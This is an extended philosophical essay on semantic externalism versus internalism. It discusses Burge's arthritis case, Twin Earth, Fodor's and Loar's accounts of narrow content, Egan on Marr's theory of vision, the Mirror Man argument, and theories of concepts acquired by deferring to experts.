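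An externalist can still answer that Bert has one concept with two labels and hasn't noticed, like Oscar, who doesn't know that "beech" and "Buche" mean the same. Segal assumes that if a rational person accepts one sentence and rejects another that differs in a single word, the two words express different concepts for that person. Frances (2016) argues that internalist arguments like this one, which appeal to concepts and rationality, are flawed in many ways and can't be repaired. But giving up the assumption would be awkward for Burge, because he used something very close to it to distinguish believing that masts are made of aluminum from believing that they are made of the thirteenth element.

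### Why we say "arthritis" anyway

If the patient doesn't have the concept of arthritis, it is puzzling that nearly everyone will say he believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Segal's explanation starts with an example of Davidson's. A man says he has a hippopotamus in his fridge, and we suppose he believes it. Then he adds that it is about as big as a tennis ball, with a wrinkly orange skin and a pleasant, tart taste. We now say he believes he has an orange in his fridge.

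We reinterpret people in less bizarre cases too. Suppose a man complains of rheumatism in his wrists and explains that "rheumatism" just means inflammation of the joints. We will probably report that he thinks he has arthritis. According to Segal, we treat Burge's patient differently because he hasn't told us exactly what he takes "arthritis" to mean and we have no short word for whatever it is, so repeating his own word is easiest.

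Segal adds that a belief report is true if the sentence we use to state the belief is similar enough in content to one of the person's beliefs. The context determines how similar is enough, so "He thinks he has arthritis in his thigh" can be true in casual conversation and false in a careful study of the patient's mind.

The explanation implies that we should become less willing to use "arthritis" as we learn more about what the patient has in mind, and readers can check this against their own reactions. Segal thinks we do become less willing. If the patient said that arthritis was a hereditary condition in which white blood cells attack the bones and muscles, Segal would no longer find it natural to say that the patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. I expect some readers to disagree and say that this patient just has more false beliefs about arthritis than the first one.

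The internalist also has trouble saying which concept the patient has, since the patient may never have considered whether a stiff neck or a sore tendon would count. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* defends Burge by arguing that no alternative concept matches the patient's understanding, because he himself thinks his understanding is partial. The objection is more serious for Crane, who gives the patient the definite concept of tharthritis, than for Segal, who leaves open exactly what the patient's concept covers. Other examples suit the internalist better. In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas discusses one of Burge's examples about perception. The natural reply there is that the perceiver has a single concept covering both shadows and cracks, so it is at least clear what the broader concept includes.

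### Doubts about shared meanings

Davidson rejected the idea that the linguistic habits of the people around us determine what we mean and think. Wikforss describes Davidson's version of the arthritis case in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*. Davidson supposes that he himself thinks "arthritis" applies to inflamed joints only when calcium deposits are the cause, and that a friend knows better. Both say, "Carl has arthritis." If Smith reports that both believe Carl has arthritis, he will mislead his audience unless he mentions Davidson's odd idea about calcium. Davidson concluded that he and his friend had expressed different thoughts.

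That conclusion does not follow, because a report can mislead without being false. Suppose two people believe that a shop is open, one of them because she thinks it never closes. Reporting only that both believe it is open leaves out something useful, but the report is true.

Noam Chomsky's objection is more general. Burge says that the patient has broken a norm of his community's language, but Chomsky doubted that there is any such language for a serious theory to study. In a passage that Ruth Millikan quotes in *In defense of public language* (2003), he calls the notion of a common, public language "useless for any form of theoretical explanation". He also found it striking that philosophers constantly rely on this notion but hardly ever try to say what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chomsky holds that a person has a language if it is represented by the language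 faculty, a component of the person's brain.

Dialects illustrate the difficulty. Traditional village speech changes gradually across the border between the Netherlands and Germany, and politics and schooling, more than grammar, decided which villages speak Dutch. On Chomsky's approach, one can describe the consultation without mentioning a public language. Two people use a word differently, and one may decide to copy the other.

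Chomsky also made an argument about explaining behaviour, which a linguist's course notes, *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, illustrate with a ball. If you throw a ball at my face, I flinch. I would flinch the same way at an illusion of a ball, but not at a real ball I failed to notice. My state of mind and what reaches my senses therefore explain the flinch, so a science of behaviour should study the individual in isolation.

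An externalist can accept all this about flinching. Burge's claim is about what the patient's belief is true of, and a theory of bodily movements might not need to include that. Burge also doesn't need languages to have sharp borders, because a patient in a border village can rely on the village doctor whether or not anyone can say which language they are speaking. Chomsky's criticism is more effective against the idea that a word has one correct use throughout a community. If the patient's physiotherapist uses "arthritis" more loosely than his doctor does, Burge has to explain why the doctor's use determines which concept the patient has.

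### A mistake about a word or about a disease

The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Wikforss with Crane, but her reply is different. She accepts that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis and is wrong about his thigh. She denies only that his counterpart has a different concept. She first made the argument in 1998 and developed it in a 2001 article. It goes like this:

1. Burge's argument requires the patient's mistake to be conceptual, a failure to grasp what arthritis is by definition. If he has merely got a fact wrong, then a community that disagrees with his doctor might just have a different theory of the same disease.
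2. So "arthritis occurs only in joints" must be true in a special way, such that nobody could give it up without changing the meaning of "arthritis".
3. Burge doesn't defend anything so strong. He agrees with W. V. Quine that there is no sharp line between truths of meaning and truths about the world. He says only that we check some claims in a dictionary and others by investigation.
4. But dictionaries can change because of a discovery. Doctors might find that a virus that inflames the joints also inflames the ligaments, and widen the definition to match. The counterpart's doctors might have done just that, and then he and the patient have the same belief.

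On this account, the patient has the standard concept because he mostly uses the word correctly, not because he relies on experts. Wikforss later added a criticism of how Burge decides whom to reinterpret. She asks why, if conceptual mistakes call for reinterpretation when a man calls a fruit drink "orangutan", they don't also call for it in the patient's case. And if reinterpreting the patient seems wrong because he otherwise uses the word so competently, perhaps his mistake isn't conceptual.

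Sawyer made two replies. The first was that Burge is entitled to stipulate what "arthritis" correctly applies to. Wikforss had anticipated this reply in 1998. She wrote that Burge may invent a language in which a definition can't be revised, but then he can't use our reactions to English to support his verdict, and he does rely on them.

I think Sawyer's reply succeeds, because some English words do work as Burge stipulated. Some of the evidence comes from Segal, who does not side with Burge. He points out that "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints. More than 200 conditions can cause it, including gout, injury and syphilis, so the word doesn't name a single disease whose nature doctors could discover. If a virus that causes arthritis turned out to inflame ligaments as well, doctors would have learned that one cause of arthritis has other effects, not that arthritis can occur in ligaments.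 "Brisket" is a clearer example. If the butchers in one town use the word only for beef and those in the next town also use it for lamb, neither group is mistaken about meat.

Wikforss's description does fit diseases that doctors identify by their cause. When doctors traced consumption of the lungs and certain deformities of the spine to the same bacterium, they learned that tuberculosis can affect the spine, and a patient who had suspected this would have been right. Her argument is therefore a good reason to choose examples carefully, but it doesn't show that every apparent conceptual mistake is a factual one.

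Sawyer's second reply is that Wikforss's objection doesn't affect the sofa case, because that case involves no conceptual mistake. Sawyer admits that the difference in thought there comes ultimately from the physical environment, but thinks this hardly matters, because the resulting externalism covers just as many concepts. It does matter if the question is whether other people's use of a word can make the difference by itself. To show that it can, Burge still needs a case like arthritis or brisket, or a new argument. In *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, Sorgiovanni offers an argument that is meant not to depend on anyone grasping a concept incompletely.

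### Segal's question about the sofa

Segal thinks the sofa doubter also has a concept of his own. He suggests asking the man whether a long upholstered seat that someone built purely for sitting on would be a sofa. If he says no, on the grounds that sofas are essentially works of art or religious objects, his word "sofa" excludes the things ours applies to. If he says yes, but insists that such a sofa would be unusual, his word covers both furniture and fragile religious objects. Either way, his concept doesn't apply to all and only sofas.

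Segal tells a story to show that we can use "sofa" in the second way ourselves. In the story, a secret religious order makes most of the world's sofas, and its members worship sofas too delicate to bear any weight. Segal says that anyone who can imagine this has stopped using "sofa" in its normal sense, which requires that sofas be for sitting on.

A follower of Burge will say that in this exercise we kept the normal sense of "sofa" and imagined that sofas had turned out to be something unexpected, just as Putnam imagined that pencils had turned out to be organisms. Segal's question to the doubter has the same weakness, because the man's answer will depend on his theory of sofas, and a false theory can lead him to a false answer about what would count as one. The question reveals what his concept covers only if his own verdicts settle that, which is the point in dispute. Segal does have one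 advantage, since it is harder to say that a man who rejects the experts' definition relies on them to determine what his word applies to.

### Disagreement, correction and the number of concepts

The patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor says that he doesn't. If Crane is right, they aren't contradicting each other. He means that he has tharthritis there, she means that he doesn't have arthritis there, and both are right. An internalist can say that they disagree about how to use a word, which is fairly plausible in this conversation. Segal points out that the doctor can correct the patient without examining him. He also doubts Burge's remark that the patient will be relieved. Learning a definition seldom gives a patient good news about his health, and whatever inflamed this patient's joints could also be causing the pain in his thigh.

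The internalist has more trouble when nobody is discussing the word. Suppose a leaflet in the waiting room says, correctly, that exactly a third of the clinic's patients have arthritis, and the patient reads it carefully and believes it. If his word also covers ailments outside the joints, he now believes that exactly a third of them have tharthritis. An accurate leaflet has then given him a false belief if any patient there has such an ailment only in the thigh.

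The patient's readiness to admit his mistake is a related problem for the internalist reply. An American in London who asks for "chips" and gets hot fried potatoes learns that the British use the word differently, but she doesn't conclude that her old beliefs about chips were false. If the patient has a concept of his own, he ought to react as she does.

Segal answers that a concept can persist while its content changes, as a living thing persists while it grows. Some psychologists think that three-year-olds have a simplified concept of belief, which develops into the adult one. In this sense, the patient is right that he has the same concept before and after seeing the doctor, although it now applies to fewer things. This explains why the consultation doesn't feel to him like learning a new word, but not why he thinks his earlier belief was false, since on Segal's view it may well have been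 true when he held it. An internalist could add that the patient did have one false belief, about what doctors call "arthritis", and that this is the belief he gives up. That account is consistent, but it implies that the patient is wrong about which of his beliefs was false.

The internalist reply also risks producing too many concepts. If there were ten yes-or-no questions about what counts as arthritis, such as whether it can be brief or whether an injury can cause it, and every combination of answers made a different concept, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, concepts for this one word. Wikforss thinks that a view like Davidson's would leave people with almost no thoughts in common, because any two speakers disagree about something of this kind. The internalist can reduce the number by counting only the answers that a speaker treats as part of the definition, but this requires distinguishing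 matters of definition from matters of fact. Wikforss criticized Burge for relying on that distinction without being entitled to it, and Crane and Segal need it as much as he does.

Segal accepts that concepts greatly outnumber words, even when nobody has misunderstood anything. He imagines an Englishwoman, Sonia, who sees brown birds in Australia that the locals call "blackbirds". They are females of the species she knows from home, but she reasonably takes them for another kind of bird, so she has two concepts for one word. Sawyer objected that if concepts vary this much, psychologists will find few that many people share. Segal replied that small differences between concepts rarely matter, and that scientists often ignore small differences, as when astronomers treat the planets as spheres. This is a fair answer about psychology, where a generalisation can hold for many people whose concepts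 are only roughly alike. It helps less with the leaflet, because two very similar beliefs can differ in whether they are true.

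## The two-content reply: a shared inner content alongside the wide one

Crane and Segal deny that Burge's patient has a false belief about arthritis. But much of the case for narrow content comes from philosophers who concede that he has one. They also accept Putnam's verdict about water, but hold that both verdicts concern only one of two kinds of content. On this view, the patient's belief has a wide content, which differs from that of his counterpart's belief, and a narrow content, which the two men share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the position moderate internalism and says that "moderate externalism" would be an equally good name.

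Oscar1 and Oscar2 are both thirsty, and each reaches for the glass in front of him. Oscar1 wants water and Oscar2 wants twater, but it seems odd to explain their actions differently, and this is the motive for the two-content reply. Their arms move the same way because the same things are happening in their brains, and Oscar1's arm would have moved just as it did if the glass had held XYZ.

### Causes inside the body

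Jerry Fodor, Putnam's former student, turned this thought into an argument in *Psychosemantics* (1987):

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their content.
2. What a thing has the power to cause depends only on what it is like inside, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in wide content.
4. So the content that explains behaviour must be something other than wide content, and duplicates must share it.

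Two points support premise 2. First, a person's surroundings can affect what she does only by affecting her body. Second, we compare powers in the same setting, so an astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Likewise, Oscar2 can't get water from his tap at home, but he could from Oscar1's.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, retells another of Fodor's examples, which involves a coin. Every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain dime of Fodor's lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up, so Fodor can change every particle's kind by turning the dime over. He thought it would be "mad" to take this distinction seriously in physics, and that distinguishing the twins' thoughts in scientific psychology would be the same mistake. He didn't deny that people distinguish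 them in ordinary talk. According to Macdonald (1998), in *Externalism and Norms*, Fodor accepted externalism about content but rejected it as a way to sort mental states in scientific psychology.

An externalist can object that the twins do behave differently, since one asks for water and the other asks for twater. Fodor replied that their brain states would then have different effects and so would have to be different kinds of brain state, which he considered absurd. Egan responded with an example of two physically identical answering machines. One, built for single people, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The messages differ although the machines don't, because what counts as the same message depends partly on the setting. Egan thought the example counted equally against the externalist,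 because if the setting can explain the difference in behaviour, no difference in the twins' minds is needed to explain it.

Her main criticism was that premise 2 confuses causing a thing with classifying it. Burge held that what is in a distant lake helps determine which kind of thought Oscar is having, not that the lake affects what happens in Oscar's head. Sciences often classify things by their history or surroundings. Geologists tell igneous from sedimentary rock by how it formed. If animals just like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Burge's own example was an organ that works just like a heart but whose function is to pump waste.

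Fodor tried again in 1991, now allowing that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect what a thing can cause. But he thought that thoughts about water lead to requests for water, rather than twater, simply because of how we describe the requests, and that this kind of logical connection couldn't be causal. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that his reasons either fail to exclude wide content or exclude every relational property in science. The coin example doesn't settle the matter because, as Egan noted, the trouble with H-particles is that they explain nothing physicists couldn't already explain. We have to look at psychology to decide whether wide content explains anything.

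### A function from surroundings to contents

Fodor still had to say what narrow content is. His answer was that it is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is a thinker's surroundings, and the output is a wide content. If *n* is the narrow content of the thought that both Oscars express with "Water is wet", then:

- *n*(surroundings with H2O) = the content that water is wet
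- *n*(surroundings with XYZ) = the content that twater is wet

The same recipe works for the patient and his counterpart if the surroundings include how other people use "arthritis". The surroundings must also include the thinker's past, because if someone swapped the two Oscars overnight, Oscar1 would wake up on Twin Earth still thinking about water and would mistake the XYZ in his glass for water.

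*Is Narrow Content the Same As Content of Narrow State Types Opaquely Taxonomized?* traces the idea to David Kaplan's notion of character, the meaning that "I" keeps no matter who is speaking. Fodor applied a similar notion to whole thoughts.

Fodor admitted that, on this view, nobody can say in English what a narrow content is, because any English sentence already has a wide content. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested a notation with brackets, in which "believes that [water is wet]" would be true of Oscar1 and all his duplicates, wherever they live. But this description would also be true of a chemist who believes that water is wet, so the notation would give her thought the same narrow content as Oscar1's. That defeats the notation's purpose, since she and Oscar1 would reason quite differently about water.

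Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block made the more basic objection that Fodor's functions aren't contents at all. A belief's content is supposed to settle what it takes for the belief to be true. Suppose both Oscars think, "Lake Superior is full of water," and the lake is full of XYZ. Oscar2's thought is true and Oscar1's is false, so the function they share doesn't settle what it takes for their thoughts to be true. Stalnaker concluded that Fodor's narrow content was only syntax, the role a mental symbol plays in a computation regardless of what it stands for. Fodor had anticipated this objection. In a passage that Stich uses as an epigraph to *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Fodor has his conscience accuse him of going over to Stich's side, and he admits to "a 'no content' account of narrow content".

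The comparison with "I" weakens the objection somewhat. "I am hungry" isn't true or false until somebody says it, and no one infers that "I" is meaningless. But Fodor's argument began from the premise that beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, and that premise is attractive because people act on how they take the world to be. A function that doesn't represent the world as being any particular way is poorly suited to be the content that causes behaviour.

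The diagonal of a two-dimensional table would give the function truth conditions, but Block and Stalnaker asked which environments the table should include. If we include every environment in which the same mental symbols occur, we must include some in which the symbols for "water is wet" mean that dogs have fur. If we include only environments in which the symbols mean that water is wet, we leave out Twin Earth. And if we include those in which the symbols have the same narrow content, we have to know the narrow content before we can build the table.

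Stich objected instead that narrow content sorts mental states too coarsely to be useful in a serious scientific psychology. Fodor himself eventually gave up narrow content. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he still held that thinking is computation, but, as Brook and Stainton summarize his position in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, "Narrow content is out". His change of mind left the view without its best-known defender, though it isn't an argument against the view.

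### "Arthritis" and "arthrite"

Brian Loar defended narrow content without relying on Fodor's function. In a 1988 paper, he argued that belief reports reveal less about the believer's mind than Burge assumed. He distinguished a belief's social content, which a "that" clause gives, from its psychological content, which is how the believer conceives of things and explains what she does. He then tried to show that either can vary while the other stays the same.

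In Egan's retelling, Paul is an English speaker who believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears about a disease called "arthrite". He doesn't realize that this is the French word for arthritis, and, being a bit of a hypochondriac, he decides that he has that in his ankles too. Paul also believes that people with arthritis in their ankles should take aspirin. This leads him to the medicine cabinet when combined with the belief he formed in English, but not when combined with the one he formed in Paris. The two beliefs affect his behavior differently, yet the same report describes both, that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles.

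The other half of the argument concerns a diary whose author lived on either Earth or Twin Earth, though we don't know which. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand at once why she stayed on the beach. If somebody objects that she may never have had a thought about water, we can say instead that she thought the local liquid in the lakes and oceans was too rough, and the explanation still seems complete. So a writer on Earth and one on Twin Earth can have the same psychological content, even though different reports are true of them.

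This challenges the first premise of Burge's arthritis argument. Burge held that "arthritis", in a report of what the patient believes, describes how he thinks of his illness. If Loar is right, the word is at best a rough guide to this, since it is the right word for both of Paul's beliefs. We must report the patient's belief and his counterpart's differently, but it doesn't follow that they think of their illnesses differently. Loar can reach this conclusion without disputing any of the reports, unlike Segal, whose story about the photocopied article develops Loar's argument.

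One could try to restore the match between reports and thoughts by saying that Paul believes he has one ailment called "arthritis" and another called "arthrite". Egan replied that Paul's beliefs seem to be about his ankles, not about words. Burge gave the descriptivists the same reply about the patient and his thigh.

A better answer for the externalist is to agree that Paul has two ways of thinking of arthritis but deny that either is narrow. Burge already thought that there can be several concepts of one disease. Each of Paul's beliefs would be false if his trouble turned out to be in the muscles of his ankles, and each is about arthritis because English or French speakers use a word for it. In Stalnaker's version of this answer, belief states themselves are no less "causally and socially infected" than the language we report them in. So the example shows that belief reports leave something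 out, but not that what they leave out is fixed inside the head.

The diary makes it plausible that one explanation covers both writers. But the substitute explanation uses words like "liquid", "lake" and "ocean", and Burge thinks his argument applies to nearly all such words. Loar answered that we can recognize a shared way of thinking without being able to put it into a "that" clause, for example by quoting what the person said and adding facts that help us interpret it. McKinsey, also an internalist, holds instead that some "that" clauses do express narrow content, namely those whose words all have narrow meanings.

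Loar took what the two diarists share to be the belief's conceptual role, its pattern of connections with the person's other beliefs, perceptions and actions. Block had proposed a similar theory, which works best for logical words. If someone who believes P and believes Q tends to believe "P \* Q", and someone who believes "P \* Q" tends to believe each of P and Q, then "\*" presumably means "and". It is much less clear which connections matter for "arthritis". If they all do, the patient's concept changes whenever he learns about a new ointment. Block also left open whether a conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content, so the objection that Stalnaker and Block made to Fodor's proposal can also be made to Loar's.

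### What Marr's theory of vision is about

Burge thought that psychologists already classify mental states by their relations to the environment. His main example, in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), was David Marr's theory of early vision, which explains how the visual system recovers three-dimensional shapes from flat images on the retina. Many different scenes could produce the same image, so the system has to rely on assumptions that are usually true. One such assumption, from Shimon Ullman, is that moving things are mostly rigid. Ullman proved that if a body is rigid, three distinct views of four of its points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine its structure.

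Burge argues, roughly, that Marr's theory classifies visual states by what they represent, which depends on what normally causes them. In a world with other objects, and perhaps other laws of optics, different things could regularly have caused exactly the same events in a person's eyes and nerves. Her visual states would then have represented those things, although nothing inside her would have been different. Burge concludes that the theory doesn't classify visual states only by what is inside the person.

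Segal denied that Marr's theory ties a visual state to its normal causes in our world. He thought the state has a less specific content, which would be the same in Burge's other world. Egan found this hard to believe, because such a content would have to cover every possible normal cause, and it is unclear what it would help to explain.

Egan herself thought that Marr's theory, strictly speaking, isn't about content of either kind. Marr described vision at three levels: the function the system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The first representation the system builds, the primal sketch, consists of blobs, line endings and other features of the image, not of objects in the world. If we moved someone to a world where different things caused their images, their visual system would still compute the same functions, and Marr's theory would still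 be true of it. Egan thought Marr talked about surfaces and shapes to make the mathematics intelligible and to show why such a system does well in a world like ours.

Egan accepts that a theory of vision should help us understand how seeing contributes to a creature's success in its surroundings. Burge can reply that the part of Marr's account that mentions surfaces helps provide this understanding, so it is not obvious why it should count as mere exposition. The dispute is partly about where a theory ends and its explanation begins, and Egan admitted that philosophers had no good way of drawing that line. She concluded that psychology is sometimes individualistic and sometimes not. A theory of the mechanism behind an ability will probably ignore the environment, while a theory of how people behave in a particular setting, as in social psychology, will probably mention it.

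Neither reading does much to support the two-content view. If Burge is right, at least one successful theory uses wide content, and if Egan is right, that theory uses no content at all. Only Segal's interpretation would vindicate narrow content here. The example also doesn't involve other speakers, so even if Burge is entirely right about Marr, that would not affect the arthritis case.

### How outside facts can explain behaviour

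Fodor's argument still raises the fair question of how a fact about distant lakes or other people's use of a word could help explain why somebody's arm moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers.

The simplest analogy uses a mosquito bite. We say that a bite caused a swelling, although a mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. Perhaps a belief about water similarly causes behaviour through an inner state. The worry is that the inner state alone would then account for the behaviour. Skin in the same condition would swell just as much if a laboratory needle had caused that condition.

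Fred Dretske argued that wide content explains how a person's brain came to be wired as it is, and that this wiring explains the person's movements. When a woman's intention to drink water makes her raise a glass, a state of her brain triggers the movement, and physiologists can explain how. They can also ask how that state came to have the function of triggering such movements. Dretske answered this second question by appealing to what the state is about.

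Timothy Williamson pointed to actions that take longer. Suppose Oscar1 sets out to collect water samples for a chemist over a year. He will try the tap, find it dry, walk to the river, find it frozen and come back with a hammer. Nobody could predict these movements from his inner state on the first morning, because each depends on what he has just found. But anyone who knows that he wants water can predict fairly safely that he will end up with a shelf full of it.

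The example shows that wide contents can be useful in explanations, so Fodor was wrong if he thought they had no place there. It is weaker evidence that narrow contents are useless. Oscar2 would go about the same task just as persistently and fill his shelf with XYZ, and a psychologist who wanted one generalization to cover both men would still need a description that fits both.

### Mirror Man

*Narrow Content* (2018), by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, argues that there is no such description, or none worth having. They grant that some rule will assign duplicates the same contents, but ask whether any such rule can also do something useful. At a minimum, they require that the content it assigns to a thought settle whether the thought is true, given the situation in which it occurs.

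It is hard to say what a situation includes. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks, "I am in room 250," but only one is right. They live in the same possible world and their thoughts have the same narrow content, so truth must also depend on who is thinking. Most defenders of narrow content agree, which is why two-dimensionalists put a person and a time at the centre of each world. In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) use a character called Loop Lady to show that the time is needed. Her inner life repeats endlessly, and a thought that is true on one occasion can be false on the next.

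Their main character is Mirror Man, whose left half, brain included, is an exact mirror image of his right. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on one side of him, and a perfect wax copy of Fine stands on the other. With each hemisphere, Mirror Man thinks "Kit is human" about the figure on that side. Only the thought about Fine is true. But both thoughts belong to the same person, at the same time, in the same world, and they play matching roles in his inner life, so any narrow content they have must be the same.

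A defender could add the thought itself to the situation, so that truth depends on the world, the person, the time and which thought it is. That removes the contradiction, but it makes the requirement too easy to meet. We could then assign a single content to every thought anyone has ever had, and attribute all differences in truth to differences in situation. The change also doesn't help narrow content explain rationality, and that was one of the reasons for believing in narrow content. Mirror Man's first thought trivially follows from itself but not from his second, and a content that both thoughts share can't explain this difference.

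Fodor's function has a similar problem, even though Fodor never said it had truth conditions. If the input is just Mirror Man's surroundings, the function yields one wide content for two thoughts that are about different things. To yield two, its input must include the separate history of each thought. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Pietroski*, likewise argue that Mirror Man remains a problem even if we give up contents that determine whether a thought is true in a situation.

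### Replies to Mirror Man

Chalmers, in a review also titled *Narrow Content*, thinks the argument succeeds against a certain kind of content but has little to do with the environment. He imagines a galaxy that is symmetrical in the way Mirror Man is. A thinker in it has two matching thoughts about two matching people, each thought being that the person is being observed. An observer outside the galaxy is watching only one of them, so only one of the thoughts is true. By the same reasoning, the contents of these thoughts can't depend only on the galaxy's general character. But nobody would conclude that they depend on something outside the galaxy. They differ because they are about two particular people, both inside it.

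Chalmers therefore suggests that internalists should let content depend on particular things inside the thinker. When Mirror Man thinks of the figure on one side, the content might be something like "the cause of this experience", and his other thought would involve another experience. Nothing about the environment fixes such a content, but an exact duplicate would have a different one because his experiences are his own. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents quasi-narrow and doubt that they form an interesting category. They also object that "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" seems knowable without investigation. If each occurrence of the name had a content involving that very occurrence, one would have to find out that both referred to the same man. Chalmers replies that the contents could involve the mental name, which occurs twice, rather than its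 separate occurrences.

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, doubts the description of Mirror Man, which assumes that he is one person rather than two people sharing a body, and that we can point to a thought in one hemisphere and ask what it means. Stalnaker denies that we can pick out a belief apart from its content. On his approach, we ascribe a view of the world to a whole person to make sense of what that person does. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have since conceded, in a reply to Alex Byrne, that Mirror Man poses no threat to one way of assigning contents to whole thinkers. This may not help internalists much, because Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, argues that the case against internalism gets stronger if we replace the book's framework with a more traditional one.

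Jerzak also complains that the book largely neglects the explanation of behaviour, which is what many philosophers wanted narrow content for. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, object that the book's formal definitions leave out the main idea. For them, internalism is the claim that a thinker's inner state determines something that her thoughts really represent. A rule that merely pairs thoughts with truth conditions may have nothing to do with what those thoughts represent, so the rule's failure wouldn't refute internalism in their sense.

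Of these replies, Chalmers's protects internalism most, but it changes how the two-content view can explain the case of the glass on the table. Fodor and Loar wanted a content that both Oscars have, so that one explanation would cover both. If Oscar1's content involves Oscar1's experience and Oscar2's involves Oscar2's, the two men no longer share a content. Their contents have the same form, much like those of two people who each think "I am thirsty", and a psychologist who wants a single generalization would have to state it in terms of that form.

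## What does it take to have a concept by deferring to others?

Nearly every reply to Burge mentions the arthritis patient's readiness to accept correction. Chalmers made it part of how the patient thinks of arthritis, and Crane treated it as another disposition that the patient shares with his counterpart. How good these replies are depends on what deferring is, and on how much a person has to understand before deferring can give him a concept.

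### From a parrot to a specialist

These speakers understand their words to very different degrees:

1. A parrot says "I have arthritis."
2. A diner who knows no Czech looks at a Czech menu and says that she will have "kachna" for lunch. (It means duck.)
3. A student asks his teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, and what that means.
4. A woman tells her husband that she has arthritis, because her doctor said so. She has no idea what arthritis is, except that it is an ailment.
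5. Burge's patient knows a good deal about arthritis but thinks he has it in his thigh.
6. A well-read layman knows that arthritis is inflammation of the joints but could not diagnose it.
7. A rheumatologist can do both.

*Deferential Concepts* (Recanati 2000) discusses the examples of the student and the woman, and borrows the example of the diner from Andrew Woodfield. The parrot is the easy case because it has no beliefs about ailments for a doctor to correct. The diner knows hardly anything about kachna, but she uses the word to order food and relies on Czech speakers to settle which food it means.

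Keith Donnellan suggested that the woman has come to believe only that she has some ailment called "arthritis", although the sentence she repeats to her husband means more than that. Recanati, by contrast, thinks she believes exactly what her doctor believes.

A readiness to accept correction can't be all she needs. Burge's man who takes "orangutan" for the name of a fruit drink would surely accept correction too if someone showed him an ape. Unlike the woman, he is wrong about what sort of thing the word refers to. Putnam set a higher standard for having acquired the word "tiger", but Recanati points out that someone who knows only that tigers are large cats called "tigers" falls short of it and can still think about tigers.

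Ruth Millikan, whom Recanati quotes, set a very low minimum for having a concept. She told her readers that by mentioning African dormice she had just given them a concept of African dormice, provided they understood from the name what sorts of questions they might reasonably ask. This test is usable because it separates the woman, who can sensibly ask whether arthritis is curable, from the person who thinks an orangutan is a drink and would ask questions suited to drinks, such as whether orangutans come in cartons.

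Burge's patient easily qualifies as having the concept of arthritis by deferring to others. Donnellan distinguished the ability to pick out ordinary examples of a thing from the ability to say what the word applies to in every possible case. Most people can tell water from gin but would need a chemist to tell it from the similar liquid on Twin Earth, while Putnam could not have picked out an elm in his local park. The patient recognizes arthritis in his wrists and needs his doctor only for a less typical case, so he is more like an ordinary speaker with "water" than like Putnam with "elm".

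### Peacocke's two sets of conditions

Christopher Peacocke accepted Burge's verdict on the patient but thought that fully having a concept takes more. As Greenberg explains Peacocke's theory, mastering a concept involves finding certain inferences "primitively compelling". Someone who has mastered "and", for example, finds it obvious that "P and Q" implies P, without working this out from anything else. She must also find the inference compelling because it is of that type.

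Peacocke added three weaker conditions that together are enough for us to credit a person with thoughts involving a concept:

- She is willing to assert, sincerely, some sentence containing a word for it.
- She knows roughly what kind of thing the word stands for, such as a colour.
- She defers in her use of the word to members of her linguistic community.

These conditions sort the seven speakers well. The parrot fails because it asserts nothing, and the orangutan drinker fails because he doesn't know what kind of thing his word stands for. The woman and Burge's patient meet all three conditions, even though they haven't mastered the concept.

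Greenberg objects that Peacocke gives two ways of having a thought about arthritis and never explains what they have in common. If having a concept means finding the right inferences compelling, then the patient doesn't have it. His willingness to listen to his doctor doesn't change this, because an inference he accepts only on his doctor's word is not one he finds compelling by itself. And if Peacocke may add a separate clause for people who defer, it is unclear why he shouldn't add more clauses for other people.

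Greenberg thinks some people can also have a concept without either fully understanding it or deferring to others about it. A woman who mastered a difficult concept at school may have forgotten more of it than she realizes, and she won't defer to anyone because she thinks she still understands it. Isaac Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. He could not have deferred to someone who understood limits better, since nobody did. If Newton instead had a vaguer concept of his own, it is hard to say that later mathematicians clarified the idea he was struggling with.

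### Beliefs in quotation marks

The anthropologist Dan Sperber started from a different problem, which is how people can believe things they only half understand. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, he distinguishes beliefs we simply have from reflective beliefs, which we hold because of some further belief. The further belief may supply an argument, or it may be a belief that the source is reliable. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, he adds that half-understood beliefs are always reflective, and that people hold them mainly on the authority of whoever told them. On this account, the woman must believe that her doctor can be trusted, and exactly what she believes about her health remains somewhat unclear.

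Recanati denies that it is obscure. In his earlier work he proposed that people can put a word in a kind of mental quotation marks. He wrote the result as R_x(s), where s is the word and x is the person or community the thinker defers to. The woman thinks with R_doctor(arthritis), which stands for whatever her doctor means by "arthritis". Her concept and the doctor's have the same content, arthritis, but present it differently, much as "you" and "I" present the same person differently when the doctor says "You have arthritis" and she says "I have arthritis." So her thought is about the disease, although she picks out the disease by way of a word. This is close to Chalmers's treatment of the patient.

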